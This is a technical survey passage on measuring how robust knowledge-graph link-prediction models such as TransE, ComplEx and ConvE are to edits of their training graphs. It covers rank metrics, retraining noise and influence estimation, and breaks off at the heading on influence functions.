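# Robustness of Link-Prediction Models for Knowledge Graphs: Measurement and Reliance on Spurious Patterns

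## How link-prediction models work and what it means for one to be robust

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Lyon, located in, France). Entities can be people, places, proteins, bank accounts or word senses. They form the nodes of a network, and the relations are labelled arrows between them. Google and Microsoft built very large knowledge graphs to support their search engines. *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Bhardwaj, 2022) also describes uses in fraud detection and in biomedical research, where the arrows link proteins, drugs and diseases.

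Real knowledge graphs are missing many facts. *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (Balažević, 2021) cites figures showing that in Freebase, a general-purpose graph that volunteers built on the Web, 71% of people have no recorded place of birth and 94% have no recorded parents. Adding these facts by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers train models to propose them. This task is called link prediction. Given a query with one entity missing, such as (Lyon, located in, ?), the model ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate. The missing entity can also be the head, as in (?, located in, France).

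Suppose a graph contains (Ana, born in, Lyon) and (Lyon, located in, France) but no citizenship for Ana. These two facts make France a sensible answer to the query (Ana, citizen of, ?), but they don't prove it. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) make the same point in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* about a man born in Athens. He is not necessarily Greek, so a model has to weigh such regularities against other facts in the graph.

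A model can also predict France without using Lyon. If most people in the graph are French, it can rank France first for everyone, including Ana. The French majority is then a shortcut, a regularity that predicts well on the available data but is not a reason for the fact to be true. A model that relies on Ana's birthplace and one that relies on the majority both answer her query correctly, so the answer alone can't distinguish them. Changing the graph might. If (Ana, born in, Lyon) is removed and both models are retrained, France's score should fall in the model that relied on her birthplace but barely change in the one that relied on the majority.

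### How the models score a fact

Most link-prediction models in the robustness literature are embedding models. They represent every entity and every relation as a vector (a list of numbers), and a scoring function combines the vectors of a fact's head, relation and tail into a single number, the score. A higher score means that the model rates the fact as more plausible, but the score is not necessarily a probability. In the formulas below, h, r and t are these three vectors, and i indexes their coordinates.

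Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced TransE, whose score is a negative distance:

f(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

TransE treats a relation as a step through space that should lead from the head to a point near the tail. This makes it easy for TransE to reach the sound answer about Ana. If the step for "born in" leads from Ana to Lyon and the step for "located in" leads from Lyon to France, the two steps together lead from Ana to France, and training can bring the vector for "citizen of" close to their sum. However, Lyon and Lille are both located in France, and TransE can fit both facts perfectly only if the two cities share one vector. Bhardwaj accordingly describes TransE as limited to one-to-one relations and attributes its continued popularity to its speed.

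DistMult comes from *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014) and replaces the distance with a product:

f(h, r, t) = Σᵢ hᵢ rᵢ tᵢ

DistMult's score measures how well head and tail match, coordinate by coordinate, with the relation setting the weight of each coordinate. Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, (Lyon, located in, France) and (France, located in, Lyon) always receive the same score. Still, DistMult beat a more general model on Freebase data, one with a full matrix for each relation, and Bhardwaj cites a later replication in which, with careful tuning, it performed as well as the best models of the time. So a model can do well on a benchmark even when its scores carry no information about the direction of a relation.

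Trouillon and colleagues repaired the symmetry with ComplEx, which keeps DistMult's product but uses complex numbers:

f(h, r, t) = Re( Σᵢ rᵢ hᵢ t̄ᵢ )

Re takes the real part, and the bar flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part, so an entity contributes differently as head and as tail. For example, if the vectors have one coordinate, with r = i, h = 1 and t = i, the score is Re(i · 1 · (−i)) = 1. Swapping head and tail gives Re(i · i · 1) = −1. Swapping leaves the score unchanged if the relation's vector is purely real, as it should for "married to", and reverses its sign if the vector is purely imaginary.

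ConvE, introduced in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017), is a small neural network. It reshapes the head vector and the relation vector into two rectangular grids, stacks them, and slides a set of learned filters over the result, as an image-recognition network does with pixels. It then flattens the output, projects it back to the length of an entity vector, and takes the dot product with each candidate tail. It is not obvious why an image technique should help with vectors that have no spatial layout. Balažević reports that a simpler network without the reshaping predicted better, and suggests that convolution helps mainly by keeping down the number of free parameters.

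None of these four designs favours evidence about Ana over the popularity of France. If most people in the training graph are French, a model can easily fit the data by learning a vector for France that scores well with "citizen of" for nearly any person, and training may well produce such a vector.

### Training without false facts

Training starts from random vectors and moves them in small steps until true facts score higher than false ones. The trouble is that a knowledge graph contains no false facts to learn from. Bordes and colleagues generate them. For each training fact their procedure swaps either the head or the tail, never both, for a random entity, which might turn (Lyon, located in, France) into (Lyon, located in, Peru). It then adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

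max(0, γ + d(true fact) − d(corrupted fact))

where d is the distance ‖h + r − t‖ and γ is a fixed margin. Once the true fact has the smaller distance by at least γ, the pair contributes nothing more. The procedure also holds every entity vector at length 1, because training could otherwise shrink the loss simply by inflating the vectors.

Other models use different losses and more negatives. Dettmers and colleagues score a head and relation against all entities in a single pass and count a tail as a negative if the resulting triple is not in the graph. They did this for speed, because convolution is slow. On one benchmark, it cut evaluation time from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds.

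A closed-world assumption treats any fact missing from the graph as false, while an open-world assumption treats it as unknown. Link prediction makes sense only under the open-world assumption, since otherwise there would be no missing facts to predict. Training still uses a local version of the closed-world assumption. If the graph has an answer for a given head and relation, every other answer counts as false. Balažević justifies this statistically, arguing that false triples vastly outnumber true ones missing from the graph, so randomly changing a triple from the graph will very probably produce a false one.

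Swapping an entity in a known triple to create a false example can mislabel a true fact. Suppose the training graph contains (Marc, citizen of, France) but is missing (Ana, citizen of, France), a true fact that the model should predict. Swapping Marc for Ana labels that fact "false". This rarely happens when the replacement is a single random draw from 14,541 entities (the number in a common benchmark), but it happens in every pass over the data when the training scheme scores (?, citizen of, France) against all entities.

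### Ranking the answers

To evaluate a model, researchers hold back some facts as a test set, remove one entity from each, and sort all candidates by score. The correct entity's position in the sorted list is its rank. Each test fact normally yields two ranks, one with the tail missing and one with the head missing.

Many queries have several correct answers, so the raw rank can understate a model's accuracy. Suppose Inês is a citizen of both Portugal and France, with the Portuguese fact in the training graph and the French one in the test set. A model that puts Portugal first and France second has made no mistake, yet France gets rank 2. Bordes and colleagues therefore remove every candidate that would complete a fact in the training, validation or test data, apart from the test fact itself. Removing Portugal moves France up to rank 1. This filtered ranking became the standard. On FB15k,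 a Freebase extract, filtering improved TransE's mean rank from 243 to 125 and raised the share of correct entities in the top ten from 34.9% to 47.1%, with no change to the model. Filtering removes only correct answers that the dataset contains, so a correct answer missing from the dataset can still push the test entity down.

Two averages summarise the ranks. For n test facts,

MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/rank

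Hits@k = (number of test facts with rank ≤ k) / n

MRR stands for mean reciprocal rank. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Consider three test facts, with only the tail missing:

| Test fact | Rank of the correct tail | 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| (Ana, citizen of, France) | 1 | 1.00 |
| (Marc, born in, Lille) | 4 | 0.25 |
| (Inês, works for, Airbus) | 20 | 0.05 |

The MRR is (1.00 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.433. Hits@1 and Hits@3 are both 1/3, and Hits@10 is 2/3. The first fact contributes more than three quarters of the MRR, and this imbalance matters a good deal when measuring change.

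### Robustness, accuracy and sound reasons

A link-prediction model is robust to the extent that its predictions stay the same when someone changes the training graph slightly and retrains the model. To measure this, researchers train a model on the original graph and record its scores or ranks, then edit the graph, train a new model on it with the same settings, and compare the results. Two runs on the same graph will also differ somewhat, because training starts from random vectors and usually samples negative examples at random. A difference can be attributed to the edit only if it exceeds this retraining noise.

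We can't tell how robust a model is from its accuracy on the original graph. Two models could both reach the MRR of 0.433 above but differ after we delete (Ana, born in, Lyon) and retrain them. If France falls from rank 1 to rank 2 in one model and the other ranks don't change, that model's MRR drops to 0.267, a relative loss of 38%, while the other model's MRR stays at 0.433.

The model whose answer didn't change is not necessarily the better one, since it may never have used Ana's birthplace. A model with good grounds for an answer should react when those grounds are removed, but not when an editor removes an unrelated fact about a Danish football club. Whether stability is desirable depends on the edit, so a robustness figure is little evidence that a model has learned anything sound unless the edits are described.

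Robustness to changes in the training graph also differs from the kind familiar from image recognition, where researchers keep the trained model fixed, alter an image's pixels very slightly and check whether the predicted label changes. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind The Margins* that this method does not transfer to knowledge graphs because facts consist of discrete symbols, which cannot be altered slightly. Replacing Ana in the query (Ana, citizen of, ?), for example, produces a different question with its own correct answer.

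The training graph does change in practice. Memariani and colleagues point out that many graphs derive from large sources open to public editing, such as Wikidata, so extraction errors, vandalism and deliberate manipulation can all put wrong facts into the training data. Testing the effect of each candidate edit requires retraining the model, which takes too long for hundreds of thousands of facts, so much of the field relies on estimates of a fact's influence.

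### Kinds of edit

An edit either deletes a fact from the training graph or adds one. FB15k-237, a standard benchmark, has 272,115 training facts and therefore the same number of possible single deletions. An addition can combine any head, relation and tail, which gives about 50 billion possible triples for the same benchmark. That is too many to search exhaustively, so methods for choosing additions rely more on rules of thumb than methods for choosing deletions do.

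Deleting a triple removes evidence, while adding one, such as (Ana, born in, Porto), can contradict the existing evidence. But because graphs are incomplete, an added triple may happen to be true and improve the model. Memariani and colleagues therefore report both gains and losses from additions.

Edits also differ in their goal. A targeted edit is meant to change the model's prediction for one given fact. *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) allows only one deletion or addition per target fact. The deleted or added fact must be in the target's neighbourhood, meaning that it shares at least one entity with the target. A graph-wide perturbation changes a fixed share of all training facts, and its effect is measured by the model's performance on the whole test set. Memariani and colleagues use shares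 from 2% to 10%. On FB15k-237, 2% is about 5,400 facts.

Ana's case shows that the choice affects which weaknesses a test can reveal. The neighbourhood of (Ana, citizen of, France) contains (Ana, born in, Lyon) and (Lyon, located in, France), so a single targeted deletion can remove the evidence for the sound answer. The neighbourhood also contains every other French citizen in the graph. If there are thousands of them, deleting one leaves the majority intact, and a model that follows the majority will pass every such test. Exposing that shortcut requires changing many facts at once or using a test designed to detect it.

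### The benchmarks and their density

Most of the experiments use a handful of public datasets. Two of these, FB15k-237 and WN18RR, are pruned versions of older datasets in which a model could often get the test answers by reversing a training fact. Memariani and colleagues give the size and density of five of the six datasets below. Density here is the average number of times an entity occurs in the data, as head or as tail. It is calculated by doubling the total number of facts in the training, validation and test data and dividing by the number of entities. The figures for YAGO3-10 are from Dettmers and colleagues.

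| Benchmark | Content | Entities | Relations | Training facts | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | General facts from Freebase | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 42.65 |
| WN18RR | Word senses from the dictionary WordNet | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 4.54 |
| YAGO3-10 | Mostly attributes of people, such as citizenship | 123,182 | 37 | – | – |
| Nations | Relations between countries | 14 | 55 | 1,592 | 284.57 |
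| Kinship | Family relations in the Alyawarra tribe | 104 | 25 | 8,544 | 205.50 |
| UMLS | Biomedical concepts | 135 | 46 | 5,216 | 96.73 |

Entity counts vary a little between publications. Bhardwaj lists 40,559 entities for WN18RR but the same number of training facts, presumably because she leaves out entities that occur only in the held-out data. YAGO3-10 was created by selection rather than pruning. Its builders kept entities with at least ten relations each, which excludes the kind of entities with few facts that make up much of WN18RR.

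A graph's density determines how much a single fact can matter. In WN18RR, an average word sense occurs in about four training facts, so deleting one removes about a quarter of the direct evidence for that entity's vector. In Nations, an average country occurs in about 227, so deleting one removes less than half a percent. Other things being equal, a single targeted deletion should therefore do far more damage on WN18RR than on Nations, whatever the model.

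The graphs also differ in other ways. WN18RR has only 11 relations, with about 8,500 facts per relation, so a model has ample data for learning relation vectors even where it lacks enough for entity vectors. Small graphs also limit how low a correct answer can rank. The worst possible rank is 14 in Nations, which has 14 entities, but about 40,000 in WN18RR.

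## Measuring change by score and by rank

Once a researcher has edited the training graph and retrained the model, there are two ways to express how much a prediction changed. One is to compare the correct entity's score before and after the edit. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, define the influence of a training fact on a target fact this way:

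Δ = f(h, r, t) − f′(h, r, t)

Here f is the target's score from the model trained on the full graph, and f′ is its score after retraining without the fact in question. The other way to measure the change is to compare the correct entity's rank between the two models, or a value computed from it, such as the reciprocal rank or whether the entity is among the first k.

Measuring by score and measuring by rank can give different results for the same edit. Suppose that for the query (Ana, citizen of, ?) France has the highest score, 5.0, and Portugal the next highest, 4.8. Deleting fact A lowers both scores by 1.0, so France stays ahead. Deleting fact B lowers only France's score, by 0.3, so France falls below Portugal.

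| | Original graph | Without fact A | Without fact B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of France | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Score of Portugal | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Rank of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| France among the first 10 | yes | yes | yes |

Deleting A lowered the score more than three times as much as deleting B did, but only deleting B moved the correct answer out of first place. Neither deletion changed Hits@10.

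### Change in score

Scores are more informative than ranks for explaining a prediction, mainly because they are continuous. A rank changes only when one entity overtakes another, so it doesn't reflect a loss of support too small to change the order. If France had scored 9.0, deleting a fact could lower its score by 4.0 points and still leave it in first place. Someone who looked only at ranks would count that fact as irrelevant, although the model plainly relied on it.

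Scores are also preferable because they change smoothly with the model's vectors. Instance attribution methods need this smoothness because they avoid retraining by using derivatives to estimate how a small change in the training data would shift the vectors, and through them the model's output. A rank changes only in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't be used for this estimate.

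Scores from different models are on different scales. TransE's score is a negative distance and can never exceed zero, while DistMult's is a sum of products with no upper limit, so a drop of 0.3 may be large in one and trivial in the other. Scores may not even be comparable between two runs of the same model. TransE's training loss depends only on the difference between the distances of a true and a corrupted fact. A softmax loss also depends only on differences between scores, because it turns the scores of all candidates for a query into shares that add up to one, and raising every score by 1.0 leaves those shares unchanged. Neither loss fixes the overall level of the scores, so two runs can settle at different levels and still make the same predictions. The drop of 1.0 after the deletion of fact A could simply be a difference in level between the two runs. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues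 (2020) point out in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods* that a ranking only needs scores to be comparable within one set of candidates.

Some losses do fix the level. Pezeshkpour and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which passes each score x through the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and treats the result as the model's probability that the fact is true. France then starts at 0.993 and falls to 0.982 without fact A and to 0.991 without fact B. We can read these numbers as probabilities only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the facts to which it gives 0.8 are true. Training offers little reason to expect this, because most of the "false" examples are artificial and whoever trains the model chooses how many to use. The same fact will tend to get a much lower "probability" from a model trained with 500 negatives for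 each true fact, where one example in 501 is true, than from a model trained with a single negative, where half are.

Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025) warn in *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* that the order of the answers often lacks a probabilistic meaning too, so a lower-ranked answer is not necessarily less likely to be true. They propose conformal prediction, which uses held-out facts to find a cut-off and returns for each query a set of answers large enough to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%. In their tests on four benchmarks with six embedding methods, the sets met the guarantee, and their size adapted to the difficulty of the query. The method is useful for expressing uncertainty, but it doesn't make the score a sound measure of damage. The guarantee holds on average over queries, so it can't be used to convert a drop of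 0.3 in one fact's score into a drop in that fact's probability.

### Change in rank

Ranks can be compared between models and between runs even when the scores use different scales, because stretching or shifting all the scores for a query doesn't change their order. Ranks also match the task, since someone who uses link prediction to complete a graph works from the top of a sorted list.

A rank still has to be converted into a measure of damage, and the usual conversions treat the same change very differently. Reciprocal rank loses 0.5 when the correct entity falls from 1 to 2, but only 0.005 when it falls from 100 to 200. Mean rank counts the second fall as a hundred times worse than the first. Hits@10 is unaffected by either fall, because it changes only when an entity moves into or out of the top 10. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction in Knowledge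 Graphs* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) proposes the geometric mean of the ranks as a compromise. For three test facts with ranks 1, 4 and 20, it is the cube root of 80, about 4.3, against an arithmetic mean of 8.3. Doubling any one of the three ranks multiplies the geometric mean by 1.26, so a fall from 1 to 2 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 200.

The right choice depends on the purpose. Giving the most weight to the top of the list makes sense if people will only look at the first few answers. It doesn't make sense for testing whether a model used a piece of evidence, because a fall from rank 100 to 200 may reflect as much lost support as a smaller fall near the top. Berrendorf and colleagues cite an argument that MRR is seriously flawed and that researchers should not rely on it, though Hoyt and colleagues note that this is disputed.

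Ties are another source of error. If deleting some fact lowered France's score by exactly 0.2, France and Portugal would both score 4.8. Berrendorf and colleagues went through published code and found four ways of handling this:

- The optimistic rank puts the correct entity first among its equals, which gives France rank 1.
- The pessimistic rank puts it last, at 2.
- The realistic rank is the average of the optimistic and pessimistic ranks, here 1.5.
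- The non-deterministic rank is whatever position the sorting routine happens to produce.

The loss in reciprocal rank is therefore 0, 0.5 or 0.33, depending on the convention, and with the non-deterministic rank it may vary between computers. Exact ties can be common because some models give the same score to many true and false facts. A model that scores every fact identically gets a perfect MRR of 1 under the optimistic rank. The published code for ComplEx used the optimistic rank, and the code for ConvE used the non-deterministic one. Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank, which is reproducible. If all scores are tied, it places the true fact in the middle of the list, about where random scores would put it.

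When an experiment edits the training graph, the filter that removes the other recorded answers has to stay the same before and after the edit. Suppose the experiment deletes (Inês, citizen of, Portugal) and then builds the filter from the edited graph. Portugal becomes a candidate for (Inês, citizen of, ?) again, and if it scores higher than France, France drops from rank 1 to rank 2 even if the model's scores haven't changed. Adding a fact can instead improve an answer's rank by removing a higher-scoring candidate.

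Even a fixed filter can't remove true answers that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose Inês is also a citizen of Brazil, no part of the dataset records this, and the model correctly infers it from her birth in Recife. The model then ranks Brazil first and France second. If we delete her birthplace, Brazil falls, France rises to first, and the reciprocal rank goes from 0.5 to 1, even though the model has lost a correct answer. This kind of error is worst where the graph is least complete. According to a figure Balažević cites, 99% of people in Freebase have no recorded ethnicity, so for a query asking which people have a given ethnicity, the filter would lack nearly all the correct answers. The distortion in any particular result is hard to measure because doing so would require the missing facts.

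### Adjusting ranks for chance

A rank also means little without the number of candidates. Berrendorf and colleagues point out that a mean rank of 10 might be excellent among a million candidates but is no better than guessing among 20. They demonstrated the effect on entity alignment, a related task in which a model matches the entities of one knowledge graph to those of another. The candidates in this task are only the entities in the test set, and the same trained model's mean rank grew almost linearly with the size of that set.

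Their correction compares the mean rank (MR) with what random guessing would achieve. If all N positions are equally likely, the expected rank is (N + 1)/2. The adjusted mean rank index is

AMRI = 1 − (MR − 1) / (E[MR] − 1)

where E[MR] is the expected mean rank. The index is 1 if every correct entity comes first, 0 if the model does as well as chance, and negative if it does worse. Take a mean rank of 4. In Nations, with 14 entities, the expected rank is 7.5 and the index is 1 − 3/6.5 = 0.54. In FB15k-237, with 14,541 entities, the expected rank is 7,271 and the index is above 0.999. In the alignment experiment, the index hardly moved with the size of the test set.

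The index can also be used to compare benchmarks. ConvE scores 78.4% on WN18RR and 96.6% on FB15k-237, and TransE scores 88.8% and 95.6%. WN18RR has nearly three times as many entities, which would worsen the mean rank, but the index adjusts for this. Berrendorf and colleagues conclude that something else makes WN18RR harder, perhaps its sparsity.

Hoyt and colleagues extended the idea to the other metrics. For a metric M whose best value is 1, such as MRR or Hits@k,

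adjusted M = (M − E[M]) / (1 − E[M])

The expected Hits@k for random guessing is k/N. On Nations, ignoring the filter, the expected Hits@10 is therefore 10/14, or 0.714. Suppose an edit reduces Hits@10 there from 0.90 to 0.80, a relative loss of 11%. After adjustment for chance, the fall is from 0.65 to 0.30, so the model has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. On FB15k-237, the same fall would be 11% with or without the adjustment, because chance contributes less than 0.001. Filtering raises the chance level further on Nations. If it removes four or more of the 14 candidates, at most ten remain, and Hits@10 for that query is 1 however the model ranks them.

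For MRR, Hoyt and colleagues approximate the expected value by ln N/(N − 1), which treats rank as continuous. On Nations this gives 0.203, whereas averaging 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/14 gives 0.232. The discrepancy disappears on large graphs, but the adjustment matters mainly on small ones. When Hoyt and colleagues re-evaluated four models on four datasets, raw MRR tended to be higher on smaller datasets. Adjusted MRR showed no such trend once they set aside Nations, where its behaviour was "slightly erratic". The adjustment also reversed one comparison between datasets. The model TuckER had a higher raw MRR on Nations than on WN18RR, but its adjusted MRR was higher on WN18RR.

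Because the formula only shifts and rescales the metric, researchers can apply it to published results, but it can't change the order of two models, or of two edits, on the same test set. It also doesn't solve the problems of ties and unrecorded facts. Random guessing is a weak baseline too, since a model that merely follows the French majority easily beats it.

### Choosing an edit and measuring its damage

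Pezeshkpour and colleagues measure change by both score and rank. To choose an edit for a target fact, they search the facts that share its tail for the one with the largest Δ, the change in score. They report the damage as the fall in MRR and Hits@k, which are based on rank. This division is sensible in practice because score changes can be estimated without retraining, and ranks are closer to what the model's users care about.

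But choosing edits by score makes a small effect harder to interpret. In Ana's case, a method that predicted score changes perfectly would delete fact A, which lowers France's score by 1.0, rather than fact B, which lowers it by only 0.3. The rank would not change, and the model would look robust, even though deleting B would have displaced the correct answer. A method that chose by the effect on the gap between France and Portugal would have picked B. The damage from an edit chosen by score is therefore only a lower limit on what the worst single edit could do, and a model can easily look robust because the selection method is weak.

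Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the selection method in a separate experiment. For random targets on two small graphs, they removed each neighbouring fact in turn, retrained the model, and ranked the neighbours by the actual change in the target's score. They then compared this ranking with the one from their estimates. The score is the right measure for this test because the method estimates changes in score. But good agreement would show only that the estimates are accurate, not whether the model is robust, since estimates can be equally accurate for a fragile model and a robust one.

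### How much predictions change without any edit

All of these measures are subject to retraining noise, which Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024) measured in *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*. For each type of model, they searched for good training settings over 60 trials, then retrained the best model with new random seeds. They collected ten versions with nearly the same overall accuracy as the original, meaning a Hits@10 within 0.01 of its score.

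They counted a conflict when one model ranked the correct entity in the top ten and the other did not. Ambiguity is the share of test queries on which at least one of the retrained versions conflicts with the original. Discrepancy is the share on which the original conflicts with the retrained version that differs from it most. Their results include RotatE, which represents a relation as a rotation, and RESCAL, which gives each relation a full matrix.

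| Model | FB15k-237: ambiguity | FB15k-237: discrepancy | WN18RR: ambiguity | WN18RR: discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 38.5% | 14.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% |
| RotatE | 16.3% | 6.4% | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| RESCAL | 37.5% | 14.0% | 24.8% | 9.5% |
| DistMult | 32.0% | 12.0% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ComplEx | 30.8% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 8.5% |
| ConvE | 34.0% | 13.0% | 22.2% | 8.8% |

Discrepancy is the more relevant column for robustness experiments, because they usually compare one retrained model with one original. For TransE on FB15k-237, the most divergent version disagreed with the original on 14.5% of queries. Since the two had nearly the same Hits@10, about half of these disagreements, or 7% of all queries, must have been hits that the other version lost. The original ranked the correct entity in the top ten for only 45.5% of queries, so roughly one in six of its hits disappeared even though the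 training graph had not changed.

This matters a great deal if an experiment selects targets that the original model got right. The model got some of these right by luck, which won't repeat when it is retrained. Retraining also produces gains that would balance these losses, but they occur among facts that the experiment left out. Any edit, even an irrelevant one, will then appear to do damage. To avoid this, an experiment can choose the targets with one trained model and measure the "before" figure with others, trained on the same unedited graph with different seeds.

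Zhu and colleagues also derived a limit on the discrepancy. If H is the original model's Hits@k and ε is the largest allowed difference in accuracy, then

discrepancy ≤ 2(1 − H) + ε

The retrained model can gain at most the queries that the original missed, a share of 1 − H. Its losses can exceed its gains by at most ε, because its accuracy may fall by no more than that. Adding the maximum gains and losses gives the limit. The limit is therefore higher for less accurate models, but it has little practical use at the accuracies in question. For RotatE on WN18RR, with a Hits@10 of 0.547, it allows conflicts on 92% of queries, while the measured share was 7.4%. Requiring equal accuracy doesn't remove the conflicts, which persisted for ComplEx on Nations even with ε set to zero.

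Ambiguity was higher for relations with fewer facts (a rank correlation of −0.35) and slightly higher for rarer entities (−0.11). A single edit should have the most effect on these relations and entities, so large effects will tend to occur alongside high ambiguity. Ambiguity was lower on WN18 and FB15k, the unpruned predecessors of WN18RR and FB15k-237. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that models were more consistent on these datasets because they could make predictions by simply reversing a training fact. If so, stable predictions are not necessarily a sign of sound learning.

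Two studies from 2026 examined the same question with other measures. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026) trained seven types of model with five seeds each and compared the whole list of top answers as well as the position of the correct one. MRR barely varied across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.001 for most models on FB15k-237. But two runs of RotatE shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers on that dataset, and 2.3 on WN18RR. For most combinations of model and dataset, two runs gave the same first answer for at most about 60% of queries. TransE was much steadier, with two runs sharing nearly eight of their top ten answers.

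TransE is the steadiest model here, yet it has the highest ambiguity on FB15k-237 in the 2024 results. This may be partly because the measures differ. Ambiguity concerns only the correct entity, which can move in and out of the top ten while most of the model's list stays the same. Training settings also differed between the two studies. Méroué and colleagues also computed ambiguity and found that their runs mostly agreed on whether the correct entity was in the top ten. An experiment that counts changed answers will therefore need a larger allowance for noise than one that follows only the correct entity.

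They also tested the sources of variation separately. Varying only the starting vectors, only the order of the training facts, only the negative examples or only dropout (randomly switching off parts of the model during training) produced about as much instability as varying all four together. Training on a different type of graphics processor with every seed fixed had a similar effect. A researcher can't remove retraining noise by using the same seed before and after an edit, because deleting one fact from the training data can change the order and grouping of the others, and a change of order alone produced the full effect.

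The more recent study, *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026), used 20 seeds per model. For each query, it took the best rank across the 20 runs, then computed an MRR from these best ranks. If the correct entity's rank didn't depend on the seed, this "oracle" MRR would equal the ordinary one.

| Model | FB15k-237: average MRR | FB15k-237: best of 20 | WN18RR: average MRR | WN18RR: best of 20 |
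|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| DistMult | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ConvE | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| ComplEx | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| AMIE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

AMIE shows no gap because it derives explicit rules from the graph without any randomness. The gaps for the other models exaggerate the typical difference between two runs, since they come from the best of 20 attempts. Robustness experiments can involve the same kind of selection if someone tries 20 different deletions for one target, retrains once for each, and reports the largest drop. Even if none of the 20 facts matters, the largest of 20 random fluctuations may be large. Researchers need to test the chosen deletion in a fresh set of runs before attributing the drop to it.

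Combining several runs reduces the noise. Zhu and colleagues had ten models vote on each ranking. Their most effective method rescales each model's scores for a query to run from −1 to 1, which deals with the differences in units, and then adds them up. On the two datasets in the table, this cut ambiguity by 66% to 78% without lowering Hits@10. Méroué and colleagues found a more limited benefit when they combined five runs and compared the top-ten lists. In a robustness experiment, voting would multiply the computation needed for every comparison, and the result would describe the combined model, which may well be more robust than any of the individual models.

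### What a robustness figure has to report

One training run before the edit and one after are therefore not enough. The model needs to be trained several times, with different seeds, on both the unedited and the edited graph. Claims about a single prediction need many more runs than claims about an average. Suppose a target's reciprocal rank switches between 1 and 0.5 from run to run, each about half the time. Its standard deviation is 0.25, and the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.16, so a true drop of 0.2 would be hard to detect. Averaged over 100 such targets, if they vary independently, the standard error falls to about 0.016, and the same drop would be easy to detect.

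Repeated runs with different seeds can show whether an edit had an effect, but testing whether the choice of edit mattered requires a control with random edits of the same kind and number. The control should draw its edits from the same pool as the method under test. If the method chooses only among facts that share an entity with the target, random deletions from the whole graph are too easy to beat, because most of them are unrelated to the target.

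Suppose the average reciprocal rank of the targets, averaged over seeds, is 0.60 on the unedited graph, 0.54 after random deletions in their neighbourhoods and 0.42 after the deletions the method chose. The chosen deletions lower the score by 0.18. Random deletions account for 0.06 of that drop, and the remaining 0.12 is due to the choice of facts. Reporting only the 0.18 would overstate how well the method finds important facts, while reporting only the 0.12 would understate how much the predictions depend on their neighbourhoods.

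The loss should be reported in both absolute and relative terms. A fall in MRR of 0.01 is a loss of 2.5% from a starting value of 0.40, but a loss of half from 0.02. Relative figures alone make weak models look fragile, because a small random fluctuation is a large share of a low score, while absolute figures alone make them look robust, because a low score cannot fall far. If the starting value is given, the reader can work out one figure from the other. On small graphs, the reader also needs the number of candidates to subtract the score that guessing would achieve. The rule for ties and the facts used for filtering should also be reported, because both can change a rank without any change in the scores.

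Training with five seeds on each of the original graph, the graph with the chosen edit and the graph with the random control edit takes 15 runs for one target, while a comparison with one seed and no control takes two. Making the edits for many targets in the same graph and retraining once per seed reduces the number of runs, but a target's prediction may then change because of an edit meant for another target.

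## Estimating which training facts a prediction depends on

Researchers must find an important fact before they can test the effect of deleting it. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining, which deletes one training fact x, retrains the model and records Δ, the drop in the score of the target fact z. This influence is positive if x supported the prediction and negative if x counted against it. For example, if the graph also listed Porto as Ana's birthplace, deleting that entry would probably raise France's score.

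Retraining the model without each training fact in turn takes too much computation. In *Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback*, Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert (2020) report that one training run on FB15k-237 takes about 15 minutes on a single graphics card. At that rate, one run for each of the roughly 270,000 facts would take 7.7 years. (Their paper gives "over 2 months", which does not match its own figures.) A thousand cards could finish the runs in three days, and the retrained models could then be used for any number of targets. But one run per deletion is not enough to separate a fact's influence from random variation between training runs, and FB15k-237 is a tiny extract of Freebase, which holds hundreds of millions of facts.

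Searching only the target's neighbourhood leaves far fewer facts to test. An average entity in FB15k-237 occurs in about 43 facts, so a target with two average entities has around 85 neighbouring facts, and testing them all takes about 21 hours per seed. However, the search misses relevant facts that contain neither of the target's entities. If the graph placed Lyon in the Rhône department and the Rhône in France, for example, (Lyon, located in, Rhône) would be part of the evidence for Ana's citizenship, but it contains neither Ana nor France. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, argue that such restrictions belong to the search method and not to the definition of an explanation, and that a wider search may find a smaller set of facts that is still effective.

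### Influence functions

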